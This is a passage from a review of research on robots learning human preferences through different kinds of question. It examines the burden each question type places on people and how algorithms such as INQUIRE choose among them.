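Even when each question is a small burden, the total can be high if many are needed. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, describes binary ratings as fast and easy to give but notes that a robot needs more of them because each provides so little information. The 2021 study compared the types over equal numbers of questions, so it did not show which type imposes the least total burden for the same amount of learning.

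Most importantly, Koppol and colleagues did not measure whether burden made the answers worse. They used answer times and confidence as signs of performance and reported no accuracy figures. Confidence is a weak substitute for accuracy, since people can be confident and wrong. Some mistakes would have been easy to identify, such as a thumbs-up for a crash or a participant's own flight that failed to land upright between the posts.

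### From burden to worse learning

That missing step is central to a survey Koppol co-wrote for the same conference. In it, Cui and colleagues drew a graph of how the choice of interaction type affects what a learner achieves. The designer starts with objectives and constraints and chooses an interaction type. This choice shapes the training data, which determine the outcome.

The interaction type affects the data directly through the form of the answer and the way the learner interprets it. A thumbs-down becomes a low score for a whole trajectory, whereas a correction becomes evidence that the altered trajectory is better than the original. The interaction type also affects the data indirectly, because it changes how people experience teaching, which affects how accurately they answer.

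Jeon and colleagues had studied how questions affect learning directly, calculating what the learner would learn from each answer if people made no mistakes. Questions can also affect learning indirectly, through the experience of the person answering. The 2021 user study examined the first part of this effect, how the question changes the person's experience. Cui and colleagues found that no existing work had directly studied how differences in that experience affect what the learner achieves.

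The survey cites research in which higher workload was associated with worse performance on other tasks. It also cites evidence that workload and usability are distinct, so measuring both may predict performance better than measuring either alone. It notes that an interface some people find hard to use can exclude their data or make it inaccurate. Such an interface can therefore bias what a learner infers about whole groups of people, as well as adding random mistakes.

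Other factors besides burden change how people teach. When a learner updates during the session, its teacher can see what it has understood and concentrate on what is missing. One study in the survey found that a robot's performance changed people's opinions of both the robot and their own teaching ability. People also demonstrate differently when they know someone is learning from them, and may choose a less efficient action to make their intention clearer. A learner that treats every demonstration as an attempt at the best possible performance will misinterpret these actions.

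Interaction types were hard to compare fairly. Cui and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks used fixed datasets or trained programs in place of human teachers, so they could not measure how people respond to different kinds of question.

The field had no agreed measure of teaching cost either. Researchers mostly used session length or people's ratings of cognitive load. Length misses part of the burden, and ratings vary widely from person to person. Bıyık and colleagues' cost term for preferences depended on a question's duration, complexity and similarity to earlier questions. Cui and colleagues called for a set of measures covering every interaction type.

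They also doubted that any single type of query would be best for a given task, and suggested that combining several might work best. A few systems already did this, including one from 2018 that chose between asking for demonstrations and asking for labels.

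## 2022 to 2026: algorithms that choose the kind of question

In December 2022 Koppol, with Tesca Fitzgerald and five others, presented *INQUIRE*, a system that chooses both the question and its interaction type. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) describe it as the first algorithm to optimise a general form of information gain across multiple interaction types. Earlier work had come close. The 2018 system had its own rules for choosing between types, and Jeon and colleagues had picked the more informative of demonstrations and preferences in gridworlds. INQUIRE covers demonstrations, preferences, corrections and binary ratings, one from each of the four groups in the 2021 study, and its tests went beyond gridworlds.

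### One cycle of INQUIRE

INQUIRE starts with a sample of guesses about the reward weights. It also generates random trajectories from the robot's current position to represent everything the robot or the person could do there.

It then considers each interaction type in turn. It translates every possible answer into trajectories that the answer supports and trajectories that the answer counts against, so that all the types can be compared on one scale.

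| Interaction type | What the robot presents | Possible answers | Favoured | Counted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing | Any trajectory in the sample | The one shown | All the others |
| Preference | Two trajectories | Either of the two | The one picked | The other one |
| Correction | One trajectory | Any trajectory in the sample | The corrected version | The robot's original |
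| Binary rating | One trajectory | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up: that trajectory. Down: all the others | Up: all the others. Down: that trajectory |

The probability that a person with weights w gives answer c depends on how the favoured trajectories, c⁺, compare with the rejected ones, c⁻:

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\sum_{\xi \in c^+} \exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi \in c^+ \cup c^-} \exp(\beta R(\xi))}$$

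For a preference, this is the usual noisily rational formula. Binary ratings need an adjustment, because even a good trajectory has only a small share of the total when it is one of a hundred. INQUIRE therefore compares the rated trajectory with the average of the others instead of their sum.

INQUIRE uses these probabilities to calculate the information gain of every possible query. It finds the best query of each type, and the robot asks the best of these and stores the answer. INQUIRE then draws new guesses at random and adjusts each one, step by step, towards weights that make all the answers so far more likely. It stops adjusting early so that the guesses stay spread out, and it uses their average as its estimate of what the person wants. The stopping point affects how much uncertainty seems to remain, so the gains are approximate.

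Suppose the plate robot considers three trips: one slow with wide clearance, one fast and close to the glasses, and one slow and close to the glasses. The third trip is worth 0 to both owners. With β = 1 and two equally likely owners, the best preference question yields 0.28 bits, a demonstration 0.26 and the best binary rating 0.23. The demonstration yields less than in the earlier example because the owner can show only these three trips and is no more reliable than someone answering a preference question.

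The scale works less well for corrections. The published formula compares each possible corrected trip with the robot's original, one pair at a time, so the probabilities of the different corrections need not add up to one. If the robot proposes the slow, close trip to the cautious owner, they add up to 2.15, including the probability of leaving the trip unchanged. That would inflate the gain from corrections. But preferences often beat corrections in the experiments, which would be hard to explain if the gain were inflated, so the software may rescale the probabilities.

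### How cost enters the choice

INQUIRE can also take account of what each type costs the person. It divides the gain Gᵢ of the best query of type i by the logarithm of that type's cost λᵢ, and picks the type with the highest result:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{G_i}{\log \lambda_i}$$

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary rating. The table applies these costs to the three trips, using natural logarithms.

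| Interaction type | Cost | Gain (bits) | Gain divided by log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Preference | 10 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Binary rating | 5 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Without costs the robot would ask for a preference, and with them it asks for a binary rating.

The logarithm greatly reduces the penalty. A demonstration costs four times as much as a binary rating, but INQUIRE divides its gain by a number less than twice as large. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If the costs above were in minutes, converting them to seconds would multiply each by 60 and put the preference first again. A cost of exactly 1 would make the robot divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

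The cost values do not come from the 2021 measurements. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite that study for its four groups and for the general point that time and effort should affect the choice, but they give no source for the four values and describe them as an example. The values also conflict with some of the measurements. In the lunar-lander task, which both studies used, people had taken longer over preferences than over demonstrations, yet INQUIRE assigns a demonstration twice the cost of a preference. A higher cost for demonstrations is more plausible when someone has to push a heavy robot arm around. The 2021 study did not measure corrections.

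### What INQUIRE asked for

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks: an abstract exercise in estimating eight hidden weights, steering a simple robot, landing a spacecraft, and placing toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza. They ran each test ten times, and the learner asked 20 questions in each run. After every question they measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones and, where the task involved behaviour, how well the robot performed in ten test situations.

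The teacher was a program that had access to the true reward and was not programmed to make mistakes. For a demonstration, it returned the best trajectory from its own random sample. For a correction, it searched for a large improvement that changed little of the robot's trajectory. It gave a thumbs-up only to trajectories in the top quarter of its sample.

When all question types were assigned the same cost, INQUIRE asked for one demonstration in the steering, landing and pizza tasks and then switched to preferences, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the landing task. In the abstract task, the researchers had disabled demonstrations because one would have revealed the answer. There INQUIRE asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions and for preferences after that.

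With costs added, the algorithm chose binary ratings more often. It used them at the start of the steering task, in the middle of the abstract task and throughout the landing task.

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared INQUIRE with DemPref, which asked for three demonstrations and then preferences, and with learners that used only one interaction type. On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned the most accurate weights and produced the best behaviour. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from the same position nearly repeats the first, so a learner limited to demonstrations soon stops learning, while INQUIRE can switch to another interaction type.

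These results support choosing the query type flexibly, but the comparison with DemPref does not isolate the effect of that choice, because DemPref also used the older volume-removal rule to pick its preference questions. In three of the four tasks, INQUIRE's choices without costs amounted to one demonstration followed by preferences, an order that a designer could fix in advance. A learner that used this fixed order and INQUIRE's method of selecting preference questions would have been a stronger baseline.

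INQUIRE also achieved the best average accuracy relative to the cost of its questions. That result comes from the version with costs, while the results for accuracy and behaviour come from the version without them. The researchers calculated the total cost using the same invented costs that INQUIRE was minimising. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can reduce a cost it is given, but not that people would find its questions less tiring.

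Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes and that the harm depends on the interaction type. A mediocre demonstration is still informative, but a mistaken thumbs-down gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant. INQUIRE used β = 20 for every type, which assumes very reliable answers. At that setting, a person would pick a trajectory worth 0.2 more than another 98% of the time. They suggest a separate β for each type, as Ghosal and colleagues had estimated. They also note that INQUIRE cannot choose the situation in which it asks, and they leave studies with people to future work.

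### Two theses from the same university

Koppol defended her doctoral dissertation, "Interactive Machine Learning from Humans: Knowledge Sharing via Mutual Feedback", in 2023, and the HARP Lab announced it on 1 September. The lab had listed her thesis proposal in May 2022 as "Interactive Learning of Individual Human Preferences". The new title suggests a move towards two-way feedback between people and machines, but the announcement does not describe the dissertation's contents.

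That November, Callaghan (2023), a co-author of INQUIRE, asked in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* what happens when the teacher and the learner use different forms of reward function. INQUIRE's tests had used the same form for both, so the correct reward function was always among the learner's guesses.

The master's thesis compares three forms. In the comparative form, the plate robot learns how much its owner cares about each feature and whether they prefer more or less of it, so it can learn that slower is better. In the target form, which Callaghan calls "Comparative+Specific", it also learns an ideal value, such as half a metre per second, and the score falls as the feature gets further from that value. In the grid form, it learns separate weights for slow, medium and fast.

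The learner chose among demonstrations, preferences, corrections and binary ratings by information gain alone, with no costs. Callaghan's formula for corrections also divides by the total over all possible corrections, which avoids the problem in INQUIRE's published version. The table gives results for a simulated pizza task with six features, averaged over ten sessions of 20 questions. Higher scores mean the learner's final attempt was closer to the teacher's ideal.

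| Teacher's reward function | Comparative learner | Grid learner | Target learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.960 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.705 |
| Target | 0.952 | 0.803 | 0.926 |

Learners usually did best when their form matched the teacher's, although with a target teacher, the comparative learner did slightly better than the target learner. In simulated lander tests with three features, the form made little difference.

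Callaghan also ran learners that used only one interaction type. In the same pizza task, learners that asked only for demonstrations scored higher than those that chose among all four types in six of the nine pairings, tied in two and scored lower in one. With a grid teacher and a target learner, for example, the demonstration-only learner scored 0.900, against 0.705 for the learner that chose among all four. Scores varied widely between sessions, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Still, the results give little support for choosing types by information gain when demonstrations are accurate and the teacher's effort isn't counted. Callaghan warns against building demonstration-only systems on this basis, because effort and frustration also matter.

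Eleven people then taught the comparative and target learners in person, answering ten questions for each learner in each task. Both learners improved at the pizza task. In the lander task, the target learner did better, while the comparative learner improved quickly at first and then got worse. Participants did not clearly notice the difference. The study had no learner restricted to one interaction type and did not measure burden, so it could not show whether choosing among types helped the people teaching.

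In the lander simulations, the learners almost always asked for demonstrations. Generating new trajectories took minutes per question, too slow for a study with people, so Callaghan used a stored set of 2,200. The learners then asked for a wider mix of question types, both in the study and when Callaghan reran the simulations with the stored set. What a person has to do may therefore depend on how many trajectories the computer has stored. The learners also performed worse with the smaller set.

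### Work since 2024

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses robots that must learn to avoid unsafe side effects. Like INQUIRE, its method chooses the kind of question to ask. It first selects the critical situations to ask about, then uses information gain to choose a feedback format. This choice takes into account each format's cost and, unlike INQUIRE, the probability that the person will respond in that format.

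That probability can change which request is best. In the earlier example, a demonstration gained 0.714 bits and a preference 0.278. If the owner always answers preference questions but agrees to only a third of requests for a demonstration, asking for a demonstration gains 0.238 bits on average, so the preference question is better. Anand and Saisubramanian found that their method learned from relatively little feedback, but they tested it in simulation, so they did not measure burden either.

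Most other recent work improves one kind of question. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) draws on discussions at three workshops to set out an agenda for robots that learn through interaction. It lists low mental and physical load among the properties that such robots should have. It also says that methods for choosing questions still need to balance the robot's learning against human factors such as cognitive load, and that simulated teachers need to be more realistic than perfect programs with added noise. It is a position paper and does not measure burden. Some of its judgements, such as that demonstrations can be "bothersome" and evaluations are simple to give, are reasonable starting points for estimating burden, but they are not numerical, and the 2021 results suggest that burden will vary by task.

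In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people comment on one video instead of choosing between two. After watching the robot reach for a spoon, a person might type that it should stay farther from the stove. The system has learned to represent trajectories and comments in the same mathematical space, so it can add the comment to the trajectory to get an imaginary, improved version. It then infers that the person prefers this version to the original, and that this improvement matters more to them than others they could have mentioned.

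Ten people taught a real robot arm with 20 remarks and with 20 comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time per question, even with typing, and the robot's behaviour got better ratings over the session (p < 0.05). Nine participants found remarks time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found remarks convenient. Hirota and colleagues measured burden through answer times and survey ratings, without a standard workload questionnaire, so the study gives little evidence about mental effort. Their system can also choose which trajectory to show, but it always asks for a remark. Remarks give people more control over the subject than preference questions do, though the system can interpret only the kinds of objects it was trained on.

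The robot can also name the subject itself. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people demonstrating a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone carrying a coffee cup past a laptop may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup. Their method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

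Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both differences). The benefit depended on giving the learning algorithm the feature each person had been asked to think about. Without this information, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named a feature also made the learned behaviour worse, by 0.017. The robot always named the right feature in this study, which it might not do in practice.

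Merker and colleagues measured burden with a standard workload questionnaire. They had expected explanations to make demonstrating easier, but average workload was 25.6 with an explanation and about 28 in each of the other conditions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.480). With or without an explanation, people had to push the same arm through the same movement. Explanations might save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but the study could not test this because everyone gave the same number.

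In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), the same researchers kept the idea of naming uncertain features but asked about them with preference questions, which they consider less effort than repeated demonstrations. The researchers made this switch themselves rather than having the robot choose the kind of question. In simulation, aiming the questions at those features improved learning by up to 30.8% over a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. With people, aiming the questions and explaining them each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more.
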